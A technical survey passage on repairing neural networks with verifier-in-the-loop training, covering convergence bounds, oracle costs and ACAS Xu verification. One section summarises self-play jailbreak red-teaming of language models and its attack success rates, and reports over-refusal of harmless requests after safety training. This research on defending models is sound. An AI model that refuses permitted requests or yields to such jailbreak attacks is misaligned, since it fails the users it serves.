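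In practice, people also use small margins to guard against rounding errors. Boetius and colleagues required a margin of 10⁻⁴ in their network repairs, but 10⁻² for the models in a database index, whose predictions could be off by 100 or 150 positions.

Tightening also helps the accumulate-and-retrain loop. If retraining brings every stored input to g ≤ −γ, each new counterexample must lie some minimum distance from all the stored ones, as in the earlier argument for a loop that tolerates violations of up to ε. Under the same assumptions, the loop therefore ends on a bounded region, and the final network has no violations.

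In the earlier example with g(θ, x) = x − θ on the interval from 0 to 1, an early-exit oracle kept the loop below θ = 1/2 forever. With γ = 0.1, each retraining moves θ at least 0.1 past the latest counterexample, so the loop ends after at most ten retrainings.

### Stopping at the first verified network

In convex problems, the trainer can use arbitrary counterexamples without storing them or retraining on them. Let θ* be a network in K with g(θ*, x) ≤ −γ on all of X. Each round has two steps:

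1. The verifier looks for an input with g(θₜ, x) > 0. If none exists, the run stops and returns θₜ.
2. Otherwise the trainer takes any such input xₜ and moves to θₜ₊₁ = Π[θₜ − (γ/G²)∇g(θₜ, xₜ)].

The second step can happen at most D²G²/γ² times. To prove this, note that g is convex in θ, so

∇g(θₜ, xₜ)·(θₜ − θ*) ≥ g(θₜ, xₜ) − g(θ*, xₜ) > γ.

The last inequality holds because the current network has a positive violation at xₜ and θ* has a violation of at most −γ there. Expanding the square as in the proof for online gradient descent, with a step size of η = γ/G², gives

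‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² < ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2ηγ + η²G² = ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − γ²/G².

Every correction therefore reduces the squared distance to θ* by more than γ²/G². The squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot fall below zero, so there are at most D²G²/γ² corrections. With D = 2, G = 1 and γ = 0.1, this bound is 400.

When T = G²D²/γ², the step size D/(G√T) from the averaging theorem equals γ/G². The two methods therefore take the same steps, but this proof does not require the worst input, so an early-exit oracle is enough. The final network can be used without averaging because the verifier has just proved that it satisfies the property. The set K can also be unbounded, since D can be replaced by the distance from θ₁ to θ*.

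A falsifier can also supply counterexamples, so the verifier only has to check networks on which the falsifier finds none. Large violations still help, because they allow larger steps. If the violation at xₜ is v and the trainer takes a step of (v + γ)/G², the squared distance falls by at least (v + γ)²/G². The guaranteed reduction for v = 9γ is therefore about 100 times the guaranteed reduction when v is near zero.

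The trainer usually doesn't know γ, but can start with a large guess and halve it whenever the number of corrections exceeds the bound for that guess. The last guess is more than half of γ, and the bounds for successive guesses form a geometric series, so the total number of corrections is less than 16/3 times the bound for a known γ, apart from one extra correction per failed guess. If a guess fails, no network in K has a margin that large.

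The bound does not depend on the number of parameters d, but when d is small, other methods need fewer corrections. Every counterexample shows that all solutions lie on one side of a hyperplane through θₜ. If each new guess is the centre of gravity of the remaining region, the number of corrections grows like d log(DG/γ). However, this centre is hard to compute when d is large.

### Perceptrons and equivalence queries

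Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, published in 1958, is a special case of this procedure. It learns a linear classifier from inputs x with labels y of +1 or −1. The violation is g = −y(θ·x), so each correction adds a multiple of yx to θ. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that a run starting at θ = 0 makes at most R²/γ² corrections if no input is longer than R and some vector θ* of length 1 has y(θ*·x) ≥ γ on every example. The step size can be chosen without knowing γ, because changing it only rescales θ and does not change the perceptron's classifications.

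Last-layer repair works much the same way when the property requires label 3 to score higher than every other label. The frozen layers' output h(x) replaces x, and a verifier chooses the examples. The step size does matter here, because training starts from the original weights.

In the late 1980s, Nick Littlestone connected online mistakes with Dana Angluin's equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, a learner proposes a complete hypothesis, and a teacher either confirms it or returns an input on which it is wrong. In repair, a complete verifier acts as the teacher. An online learner that never makes more than M mistakes needs at most M + 1 queries, because each counterexample counts as a mistake and one more query confirms the final hypothesis. Conversely, a learner that needs at most M + 1 queries can work online with at most M mistakes by keeping each hypothesis until it errs and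 treating the input it gets wrong as the counterexample.

Littlestone also found the smallest possible M for a class of classifiers, now called its Littlestone dimension. It is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of inputs in which every path of labels matches some classifier in the class. An adversary can walk down this tree and declare each prediction wrong. A set of n thresholds on a line has a dimension of about log₂ n, since the adversary can halve the remaining candidates with each input. The set of all thresholds on a continuous interval has infinite dimension because the adversary can keep halving it forever. A margin avoids this problem by making small differences between thresholds irrelevant.

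Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, apply the same idea to attacks on classifiers. Their oracle takes a classifier and a labelled example, and confirms that the classifier is right on every permitted perturbation or returns a perturbation the classifier gets wrong. The algorithm, CycleRobust, goes through the training examples repeatedly. After each error it gives the perturbation and its correct label to an online learner, and it stops after a full pass without errors.

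If some classifier in the class is right on every perturbation, the number of corrections is at most the online learner's mistake bound M, even if there are infinitely many perturbations. Every pass except the last includes at least one correction, so with m training examples the algorithm makes at most m(M + 1) oracle calls. It returns a single classifier that is robust on all the training examples.

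Montasser and colleagues prove that learning with this oracle is possible if and only if the Littlestone dimension is finite. For n thresholds, every learner needs on the order of log n calls in the worst case, even if it knows the distribution of the unaltered data. Their second algorithm can learn from fewer training examples, but it returns a majority vote and may need many more oracle calls.

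### Without convexity or a margin

The mistake bound can fail completely for a network with hidden layers. An example is the earlier two-neuron network f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x), with the requirement that f(1) and f(−1) be at least 1/2. The weights (1, −1) meet this requirement with a margin of 1/2. If training starts at (−1, −1), then f(−1) = 2 but f(1) = 0, so x = 1 is a counterexample. Both neurons are off at x = 1, so the gradient is zero and the weights never move. If the violation were convex in the weights, the bound would allow at most 32 corrections.

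For networks with smooth activation functions, a local version of the bound survives. As in the bound for averaged weights, suppose that adding (κ/2)‖θ‖² to the violation makes it convex. The key inequality then becomes

∇g(θₜ, xₜ)·(θₜ − θ*) > γ − (κ/2)‖θₜ − θ*‖².

If the initial weights are within r = √(γ/κ) of θ*, the right-hand side is at least γ/2. With a step size of γ/(2G²), each correction reduces the squared distance to θ* by at least γ²/(4G²). θ therefore stays within r of θ*, and the run ends after at most 4r²G²/γ² corrections. The condition on the initial weights is hard to check in practice because κ can be very large for a deep network, and nobody knows in advance where a suitable θ* lies.

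Without a margin, training can run forever even when the problem is convex. In the game g(θ, x) = xθ, only θ = 0 satisfies every constraint, so steps of constant size can alternate around it forever. A property has no margin if it fixes an output exactly, for example by requiring two scores to be equal. Scaling up the weights does not help, because the distances between networks grow along with the margin. If the property is a·y ≤ 0, doubling the last layer doubles both, so the ratio D/γ stays the same.

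The stopping rule is sound in all these cases, because any network that a complete verifier accepts satisfies the property, however the trainer found it. But without convexity or a margin, the loop is not guaranteed to reach such a network.

### Using the last network

Keeping the last network of the game is simple, but ordinary gradient steps may not converge. In the game g(θ, x) = xθ, suppose both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time:

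θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηxₜ and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηθₜ.

Without the limits on θ and x, the squared distance from the solution (0, 0) grows by a factor of 1 + η² each round, so the players spiral outwards. With η = 0.5, a pair that starts at distance 1 is at distance 9.3 after 20 rounds. If the players instead move in turn, small steps keep them on a bounded cycle around the solution.

In the extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976, both players make a trial step, compute the gradients there, and then use those gradients to move from their original positions. In the example, each round now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, so with η = 0.5 the distance falls from 1 to 0.125 in 20 rounds. Each round requires two gradients per player.

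Optimistic gradient descent saves one of these by using the previous gradient to predict the next:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 2η∇ₜ + η∇ₜ₋₁,

where ∇ₜ is the gradient in round t. The adversary's update is the same with the signs reversed. With suitable step sizes, the last pair of moves converges under both methods if the loss is smooth, convex in θ and concave in x. In 2020 Noah Golowich and colleagues showed that averaging can still be faster. For the extragradient method, the error of the last pair shrinks like 1/√T in the worst case, compared with 1/T for the average.

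These results rarely apply when the adversary chooses inputs to a network, because the violation is not concave in the input. They can apply when the adversary adjusts weights on a finite list of constraints and only one layer is trained. The smooth theory does not cover a worst-case oracle either, because the oracle can jump from one input to another. Against such an oracle, however, the trainer is running subgradient descent on the worst-case violation. Ohad Shamir and Tong Zhang showed in 2013 that if the steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t, the last network's worst-case violation approaches the minimum at a rate of log T/√T.

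Elenter and colleagues extend their result on optimal Lagrange multipliers to the deep networks that training produces. The extended result applies to the network from the round with the highest minimum of the Lagrangian, which may not be the last round. Its bound includes an additional error that grows with the step size and the training oracle's error. The bound is also weaker for demanding constraints, which require large multipliers.

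They tested the last network on the COMPAS data, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. The constraints limited the average change in a prediction when the gender or race in a record changed. The networks had two layers with sigmoid activations. The last network had about the same accuracy and violations as a network drawn at random from earlier rounds. In another test, they varied how rich the model was by projecting the data onto fewer dimensions. Richer models reduced the last network's largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

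This supports the common practice of keeping the last network. It does not guarantee that the network satisfies the property exactly, because the constraints are averages over people and the bound allows an error. In principle, tightening every constraint by that error would remove the violation, but the error depends on how well the networks can approximate arbitrary functions, which is hard to measure for a real network.

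### Self-play safety training

Developers of language models also use two-player training and deploy a single final model. One player writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and the other learns to answer safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that uses the same model for both roles. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender answers it, and a separate model judges the result. The defender also loses reward for refusing harmless requests, because otherwise it could be safe by refusing everything.

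Training used 26,000 requests and took two to four hours on four graphics processors. On a set of disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's rate of harmful answers fell from 74% to 37%. Training the defender on a fixed set of attacks lowered the rate only to 51%. The success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that spans several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%.

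Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of an idealised game, the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a refusal. If the defender were unsafe on some prompt, the attacker could always choose that prompt, and the defender would get −1. The defender could do better by refusing every prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium.

The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, as the paper acknowledges. It assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. If the defender draws its answers at random, the same proof shows only that the average reward is at least zero on every prompt. Since a safe answer can earn as much as 1, half of the answers to a prompt could still be unsafe. The paper's safety tests avoid random answers by setting the sampling temperature to zero.

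The extension to the game they actually train on has a further problem. They treat the ban on refusing harmless requests as a restriction on the permitted defenders and say that the theorem still applies. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction excludes. The theorem therefore needs a new assumption that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt. This is like assuming in repair that a feasible network exists.

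In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train the attacker and defender as separate models. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe to deploy as the defender. Their game, AdvGame, rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. It is not zero-sum, because in a zero-sum game the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. A judge model compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

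AdvGame deploys a moving average of the defender's weights, updated after every training step, and also uses it to generate the answers for training. The stated decay rate of 0.95 normally means that the average keeps 95% of its previous value at each step, but the printed formula would instead take 95% from the newest model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first three columns cover fixed sets of prompts. PAIR and GCG adapt to the model under attack, and GCG often produces unreadable strings.

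| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 61.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame with a fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | – | – |
| AdvGame without the moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | – | – |

Removing the moving average did more harm than keeping the attacker fixed. Part of the effect may come from the training data, which the newest model generates when there is no average. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 71.8%. Improving safety had a larger downside for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), which went from answering 98.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests to answering 69.9%.

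Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium if the players can set the probability of every answer independently. In that idealised case, the defender's best answers do not depend on the attacker. The attacker matters in practice because a network cannot learn every prompt separately, and the attacker determines which prompts the network trains on.

Even this equilibrium would not be perfectly safe, because a penalty keeps the defender close to the original model. The equilibrium probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/0.1). If the original model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, and the safe answer's reward is higher by 1, the equilibrium defender still gives the unsafe answer about once in 22,000 responses. One variant of AdvGame draws on Nash-MD, an algorithm whose last iterate provably converges,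 but only when the probabilities can be set independently.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) returns to a zero-sum design. Its judge scores each response from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). This score determines the rewards for attack and defence, which are opposite.

None of these equilibrium results covers a deployable model. The averaging theorems do not apply either, because the violation is not convex in the weights and the attacker is a falsifier, which can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. No complete verifier can check a language model of this size on every possible prompt, so the evidence for its safety consists of the attacks testers have tried.

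### Distilling an ensemble and verifying the result

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another model, the teacher. Cristian Buciluă and colleagues used this approach in 2006 to compress ensembles. In repair, the teacher can be an output ensemble f̄. Training the student f then minimises the average of ‖f(x) − f̄(x)‖² over inputs drawn from X, which requires no labelled data. If the networks in the ensemble differ only in their last layers, distillation is unnecessary, because averaging those layers gives a single network with the same outputs as the ensemble.

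The teacher's guarantee can carry over to the student if their outputs are close enough. Suppose the property is a·y ≤ c, the teacher satisfies it with a margin of γ on all of X, and the student's output is always within δ of the teacher's. The student's violation is then at most ‖a‖δ − γ, so it satisfies the property exactly if δ ≤ γ/‖a‖. But training measures the difference only at sampled inputs, and even if the average difference is small, the difference can be large at other inputs. The ACAS Xu networks are also students, trained to reproduce a large table of scores, and they still needed verification.

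It is simpler to verify the property on the student directly. The student can be as small as one of the original networks, and this check requires neither a bound on δ nor an analysis of the ensemble. If the verifier finds a counterexample x, the teacher's output f̄(x) can serve as the training target, provided it satisfies the property. Adding this pair to the training data and continuing to train gives the accumulate-and-retrain loop with targets from a teacher. For a property with an "or", the teacher's output also determines which alternative the student should satisfy at each input. The loop may still run forever, for example if the student is too small to reproduce the teacher's safe behaviour.

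Boetius and colleagues used a related procedure to repair φ₂. The original training data were unavailable, so they trained each repaired network to reproduce the original network's scores on random inputs. At the counterexamples, the original network's scores violated φ₂, so they used a penalty to enforce the property there. A verifier then checked φ₂ on the whole region. To test how well the repaired networks still worked, Boetius and colleagues compared them with the originals on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, excluding the counterexamples.

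## How many oracle calls the bounds require and what they cost

The running time of a repair depends on how many oracle calls it makes and how long each call takes. The table lists the main guarantees from the previous sections. Its examples use G = 1, D = 10 and a tolerance ε or margin γ of 0.1.

| Online player | Oracle | Main assumptions | Calls | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | worst-case oracle | violation convex in θ | G²D²/ε² | 10,000 | averaged iterate, ε-feasible |
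| Trainer | early-exit oracle | violation convex in θ, margin γ | G²D²/γ² + 1 | 10,001 | one verified network |
| Adversary (inputs) | solver | violation convex in θ, concave in x | G²D²/ε² | 10,000 | averaged iterate, 2ε-feasible |
| Both | none | violation convex in θ, concave in x | 4G²D²/ε² gradient steps each | 40,000 | averaged iterate, ε-feasible |
| Adversary (weights) | training oracle | m losses between 0 and 1 | 2 log m/ε² | 278 for 4 losses, 2,764 for a million | mixture with expected loss within ε of the best, plus the oracle's error |
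| Trainer (perturbed leader) | training oracle | d parameters, no convexity | about d³/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁴ for an ACAS Xu network | mixture |
| Neither (accumulate and retrain) | verifier and solver | bounded region | no general bound | – | one verified network, if the loop ends |
| Neither (double oracle) | verifier and training oracle | continuous violation | finite, but no known rate | – | mixture, ε-feasible in expectation |

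The perturbed-leader algorithm of Ben-Tal and colleagues is missing because its published guarantee is false.

### Worked counts

The convex bounds depend only on the ratio GD/ε. When the trainer learns online, GD limits how much the violation at any one input can differ between two networks in K. In the example, the tolerance is 1% of GD, so the run takes 100² = 10,000 calls, or about a week at one minute per verifier call. With ε = 0.01, it takes a million calls, or almost two years. The rounds cannot run in parallel, because each network depends on the previous answer, but a verifier can split a single call across many processors.

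G = 1 is optimistic for last-layer repair. Suppose the property compares two scores and the frozen layers' output has a Euclidean norm of up to 10. Then G is √2 · √101, or about 14.2. Even if K has a diameter of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 takes 20,200 calls.

Minimising the performance loss J by binary search multiplies the number of oracle calls again, because each step of the search is a complete run. Locating the best J to within 1% of its initial range takes seven steps, which raises 10,000 calls to 70,000.

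Weighted training needs fewer calls, but each call is a training run. If a run takes an hour, 278 runs take 12 days and 2,764 take 115 days. The sharper constant in the earlier proof reduces the counts to 70 and 691. *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains* (2018) argues that the method of Chen and colleagues requires too much computation for real applications, even if a near-optimal training oracle exists. Cotter and colleagues avoided most of this computation by taking snapshots from a single training run, though their theorem does not cover doing so.

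### Covering a region with a grid

With k values for each of d inputs, a grid over a continuous region supplies m = kᵈ losses for weighted training. Since log m = d log k, the number of training runs is

2d log k / ε²,

which grows only in proportion to the dimension. For the five ACAS Xu inputs with 100 values each and ε = 0.1, this gives 4,606 runs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it gives about 722,000 runs, although the grid has 10¹⁵⁶⁸ points.

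The grid must also be fine enough to limit the error between its points. With each input scaled to run from 0 to 1, every input lies within √d/(2k) of a grid point. If c is again the most that the violation can change per unit of distance, k = c√d/ε keeps the error to at most ε/2, which leaves the other half of the tolerance for the regret. With d = 5, c = 10 and ε = 0.1, k is 224 and the bound is about 21,600 rounds. Raising c to 100 increases k to 2,237 but the bound by only 43%, to about 30,900.

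The work in each round grows much faster. An ACAS Xu network needs roughly 27,000 arithmetic operations per grid point. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a large graphics processor can approach, one pass over the grid takes two and a half minutes for c = 10 and almost six months for c = 100. With ten inputs instead of five and only 100 values for each, one pass takes more than 800 years.

A verifier can check a whole grid cell at once, which removes the need to know c. But checking ten billion cells at one second each would still take over 300 years for a single network.

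The number of oracle calls also grows slowly in the 2020 boosting method of Montasser and colleagues. It is proportional to (log U)², where U is the number of allowed perturbations per example, compared with U(log U)² for an earlier reduction. On a grid, log U is again d log k, so the method needs on the order of d²(log k)² calls, but it also has to scan the whole grid.

### Structure that reduces the count

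Weighted training speeds up if some network satisfies every constraint and the training oracle is exact. The best worst-case loss is then zero, so the additive form of Chen and colleagues' second bound reduces to (log m)/T. Reaching a tolerance of 0.1 takes 14 runs for 4 losses and 139 for a million. If the oracle has an additive error of 0.01, these numbers rise to 18 and 173.

A trainer that learns online needs fewer oracle calls if g is strongly convex in θ, meaning that g(θ, x) − (μ/2)‖θ‖² is still convex in θ for some μ > 0. The trainer uses a step size of 2/(μ(t + 1)) in round t and weights the iterates in the final average in proportion to t. Bubeck proves in his monograph that the worst-case violation then exceeds its minimum by at most 2G²/(μ(T + 1)). With G = 1 and μ = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.1 takes about 200 calls and a tolerance of 0.01 about 2,000, compared with 10,000 and a million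 without strong convexity. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan allow unequal weights in their framework largely to handle such problems.

Network repair problems rarely have this curvature. For a fixed input, the violation depends on the last-layer weights only through the scores at that input, so moving the weights in most directions leaves it unchanged, even if the property squares the scores.

Adding curvature artificially does not help either. Let K be a ball of radius R around the original weights θ⁰, and add (μ/2)‖θ − θ⁰‖² to the violation. This raises the violation of a feasible network by up to μR²/2. Keeping the increase at ε/2 requires μ = ε/R². Under the faster bound, reducing the remaining error to ε/2 then takes about 4G²R²/ε² calls. Since D = 2R, this is G²D²/ε², the same as without the penalty.

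If the violation is smooth, convex in θ and concave in the adversary's variable, Nemirovski's Mirror-Prox method, a generalisation of the extragradient method, has an error of order 1/T. In 2013 Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan obtained a similar rate with optimistic updates, which use the previous gradient to predict the next. The regret depends on how far each gradient is from its prediction. When the violation is smooth and both players take small steps, successive gradients are similar, so the predictions are good.

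This applies to last-layer repair with a finite list of linear constraints, because the game is linear both in θ and in the adversary's weights. With m constraints, the number of rounds is of order GD√(log m)/ε. For a million constraints and the same G, D and ε as in the table, that is about 370 rounds, ignoring constants, but each round requires computing all million violations.

A worst-case oracle can make the gradient predictions as wrong as possible. In the game g(θ, x) = xθ, once θ changes sign every round, the previous gradient, used as the prediction, is always the opposite of the next one.

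### Smoothing and the Frank-Wolfe method

The 2024 method of Besancon and Kurtz creates smoothness where the original problem has none. They minimise the largest value of c·θ over an uncertainty set U of possible cost vectors c. This maximum has kinks where the worst c changes. Their method replaces it with

F_μ(θ) = max over c in U of [c·θ − (μ/2)‖c − c₀‖²],

where c₀ is a fixed vector in U. The penalty makes the best c unique, and that c is the gradient of F_μ. If U has diameter M, F_μ is at most μM²/2 below the original function. Its gradient changes by at most 1/μ per unit of distance.

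Each round has three steps:

1. A projection onto U finds the best c for the current θ.
2. The solver finds the decision v that minimises c·v.
3. θ moves a fraction 2/(t + 1) of the way towards v.

Step 3 moves θ by the Frank-Wolfe method, which keeps θ inside the decision set without projecting onto it but can fail to converge on a function with kinks.

If the decision set has diameter D, the error on the smoothed function after t rounds is at most 2D²/(μt). Choosing μ = ε/M² keeps the smoothing error at ε/2 or less, and the other half of the tolerance gives

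t = 4D²M²/ε².

With D = 10, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound requires 40,000 solver calls. A variant reduces μ during the run, so it does not require choosing ε in advance, and its error still shrinks like 1/√T.

Accelerated gradient descent on the same smoothed function needs only about 2DM/ε steps, or 200 in this example. But each step requires a projection onto the decision set, which can be much harder than minimising a linear function over it.

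For some kinds of structured uncertainty, the number of solver calls doesn't depend on the tolerance. Besancon and Kurtz list a method for yes-or-no decisions in which at most Γ of the n costs can deviate from their usual values. It finds the exact answer with (n − Γ)/2 + 1 solver calls, rounded up. With 100 costs and Γ = 10, that is 46 calls.

### What lower bounds rule out

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin showed, in a book that appeared in English in 1983, that 1/ε² is the best possible rate for non-smooth convex problems in high dimensions. A small example shows why. Let K be a ball of radius R around zero, with n parameters and n constraints whose violations are

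g(θ, i) = θᵢ + R/√n.

The only solution sets every parameter to −R/√n. Each oracle call reveals one constraint, and a gradient step changes only the corresponding parameter. After fewer than n calls, a trainer that starts at zero therefore still has a parameter at zero, which violates its constraint by R/√n.

With R = 5 and n = 2,500, the violation stays at 0.1 until the oracle has revealed all 2,500 constraints. The standard bound for a trainer that starts at the centre of K is also 2,500 calls, so that bound cannot be improved in general. A more complicated construction covers methods that do not follow gradients.

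The barrier applies only when the number of parameters d is large. For small d, cutting-plane methods take on the order of d log(GD/ε) oracle calls, or about 1,200 for the 255 parameters in the last layer of an ACAS Xu network.

Klein and Young, in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, prove a similar barrier for methods that use only a linear optimisation oracle. In a packing problem, m constraints with nonnegative coefficients limit the use of resources, and in a covering problem they demand minimum amounts. The width ρ measures how far an answer from the oracle can overshoot a constraint. For a relative error of ε, Klein and Young show that some problems with n variables need a number of calls of order

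min(ρ log m / ε², m^(1/2 − δ), n),

where δ is any small positive constant. When the first term is the smallest, this matches the algorithm of Plotkin, Shmoys and Tardos.

The hard problems are games with a random table of zeros and ones, in which the oracle returns one column at a time. After T calls, the answer can mix at most T columns. When the table has many rows, any such mixture has some row whose average exceeds its expected value by order √(log m/T). An error of ε therefore requires about log m/ε² columns.

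If the columns are networks and the rows are losses, this is the game of weighted training. So in the worst case, about log m/ε² networks are necessary, even if the mixture is compressed afterwards. The theorem does not contradict the 14 and 139 runs above, because the best achievable loss in the random games is well above zero. With a million losses, the term m^(1/2 − δ) is below 1,000, so the theorem does not imply that all 2,764 runs are necessary.

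A more powerful oracle can avoid the barrier. Klein and Young describe an algorithm by Daniel Bienstock and Garud Iyengar that minimises quadratic functions instead of linear ones and needs a number of calls proportional to 1/ε, though each call generally takes more computation.

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, study players who choose among N options without convexity. An optimisation oracle takes one unit of time to find the best option for any weighted list of past losses. Multiplicative weights needs only about log N rounds, but each round updates N weights. Hazan and Koren reduce the total time to about √N/ε² and prove that the dependence on √N is unavoidable, apart from logarithmic factors.

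The algorithm tracks the leaders, which are the options that have been best at some point so far. It samples about √N options at random, so one of them is likely to do as well as most of the leaders. Once a leader does better than every sampled option, at most about √N new leaders can follow, and a second procedure tracks those.

The same limit applies to zero-sum games in which each player has N moves and both have exact best-response oracles. Even finding the equilibrium value to within 1/4 takes time of order √N. The proof constructs a game in which each best response reveals only a slightly better point in a known hard search problem. So no general method can solve non-convex games quickly using only a verifier and a training oracle. If an ACAS Xu network had only two possible values for each of its 13,300 parameters, √N would be about 10²⁰⁰², though real networks may be much easier than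 these games.

For losses that change at a bounded rate, Hazan and Koren derive a running time exponential in the number of parameters. Suggala and Netrapalli's perturbed-leader bound is polynomial, but it requires a stronger oracle that also accepts a random linear term.

*Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) weakens the adversary instead. The adversary must draw each input from a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a reference distribution. For binary classes of VC dimension d, a learner with an optimisation oracle has regret of order √(dT/√σ). If the adversary must spread each input over a tenth of the range in each of five dimensions, σ is 10⁻⁵. For the same average regret, the bound then gives about 316 times as many rounds as for σ = 1. The factor is 100,000 for real-valued predictions, because that bound depends on 1/σ rather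 than 1/√σ. A worst-case oracle returns a single point, so no positive σ describes it, and the paper proves that an exponential gap remains when σ is exponentially small.

### Attack oracles and the Littlestone dimension

For classifiers, the number of calls can depend on the Littlestone dimension L instead of a margin. The table gives the bounds that Montasser and colleagues proved in 2021 for their attack oracle, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the allowed error rate on new data, d is the VC dimension, and d* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension when inputs and classifiers swap roles.

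| Best classifier in the class | Method | Training examples | Oracle calls | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never fooled | CycleRobust | L/ε | L²/ε | ε |
| never fooled | boosted vote | d(d*)²/ε | L · 2^(d²(d*)²) | ε |
| sometimes fooled | weighted majority | L/ε² | L²/ε⁴ | twice the best, plus ε |
| sometimes fooled | boosted vote | n = d(d*)²/ε² | L · 2ⁿ | the best, plus ε |

A set of a million thresholds has a Littlestone dimension of about 20. With ε = 0.1, CycleRobust therefore needs about 200 examples and 4,000 calls. The boosted vote can learn from far fewer examples when L is much larger than d, but the exponential factor makes it impractical. If d and d* are both 3, that factor is 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴.

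The lower bounds are much weaker. In the proof, the learner must identify one of many possible perturbation sets from the oracle's answers. For the million thresholds, this takes about 10 calls. For an arbitrary class, the proof gives a lower bound of only about log log L calls, which is just 2 even when L = 65,536. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether every class needs a number of calls proportional to L.

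The analysis also covers a live attacker who may miss many weaknesses. If the learner sees each successful attack along with the correct label, the attacker can succeed at most L times, however long the interaction lasts. Missed weaknesses don't affect this bound because it counts only successful attacks. If the classifier stops learning, it loses this protection against attackers who change their methods.

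A network with continuous parameters can represent infinitely many thresholds, so its Littlestone dimension L is infinite. With finite precision, L is at most the number of bits that specify the network. For an ACAS Xu network with 13,300 parameters of 32 bits each, L is at most 425,600. If a property fixes one of two labels at every input in a region, 425,601 equivalence queries are therefore enough, without assuming convexity or a margin. At one minute each, they would take about ten months. But each query would concern a majority vote of all the networks that agree with the counterexamples so far, which nobody could compute, let alone verify.

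### The price of a verifier call

Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete by encoding logic puzzles as networks. Each puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces "not z" by 1 − z. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

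1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 0 if all three terms are false and 1 otherwise. Adding these values counts the satisfied clauses, and further neurons force each input to be 0 or 1. A verifier that could always find the maximum quickly would solve every such puzzle quickly.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. Verifiers are usable because their bounds rule out most of these patterns, many at a time. Reluplex averaged 39 minutes per call on property φ₂, and at that rate 10,000 calls would take nine months. The 2026 verification competition allowed about two minutes per ACAS Xu instance, so 10,000 calls within that limit would take at most about two weeks. These times are for early-exit verifiers, and a worst-case oracle can take longer.

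### Early-exit verifiers and falsifiers in practice

Boetius and colleagues ran the same verifier, ERAN, as an early-exit oracle and as a worst-case oracle to measure how much computation the search for the worst input takes in the accumulate-and-retrain loop.

They repaired φ₂ on 34 ACAS Xu networks and made 50 repairs of a small convolutional network for MNIST. Each MNIST repair had to keep 25 images correctly classified when any pixel could change by up to 0.03. They also repaired two kinds of smaller networks, one for predicting collisions between particles and one for looking up database entries.

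On ACAS Xu and MNIST, the worst-case oracle needed fewer rounds more often than not, but the early-exit oracle took less time in most cases. Each repair had a three-hour limit. All repairs succeeded with the early-exit oracle, but only 96% of the MNIST repairs and about 82% of the ACAS Xu repairs succeeded with the worst-case oracle. On the smaller networks, total times rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. The choice of oracle hardly affected accuracy. With either oracle, the median repaired ACAS Xu network agreed with the original on 99.6% of the test grid.

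Falsifiers saved more time on MNIST, where the loop first ran a gradient attack and called the early-exit verifier only when the attack found nothing. Ideally, the verifier would run just once, to prove the final network safe, but it often found counterexamples that the attack had missed, and the loop continued. This combination was the fastest method in 70% of the MNIST repairs, compared with 26% for the early-exit verifier alone and none for the worst-case oracle alone. The attack was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found larger violations, so it could reduce both the time per round and the number of rounds.

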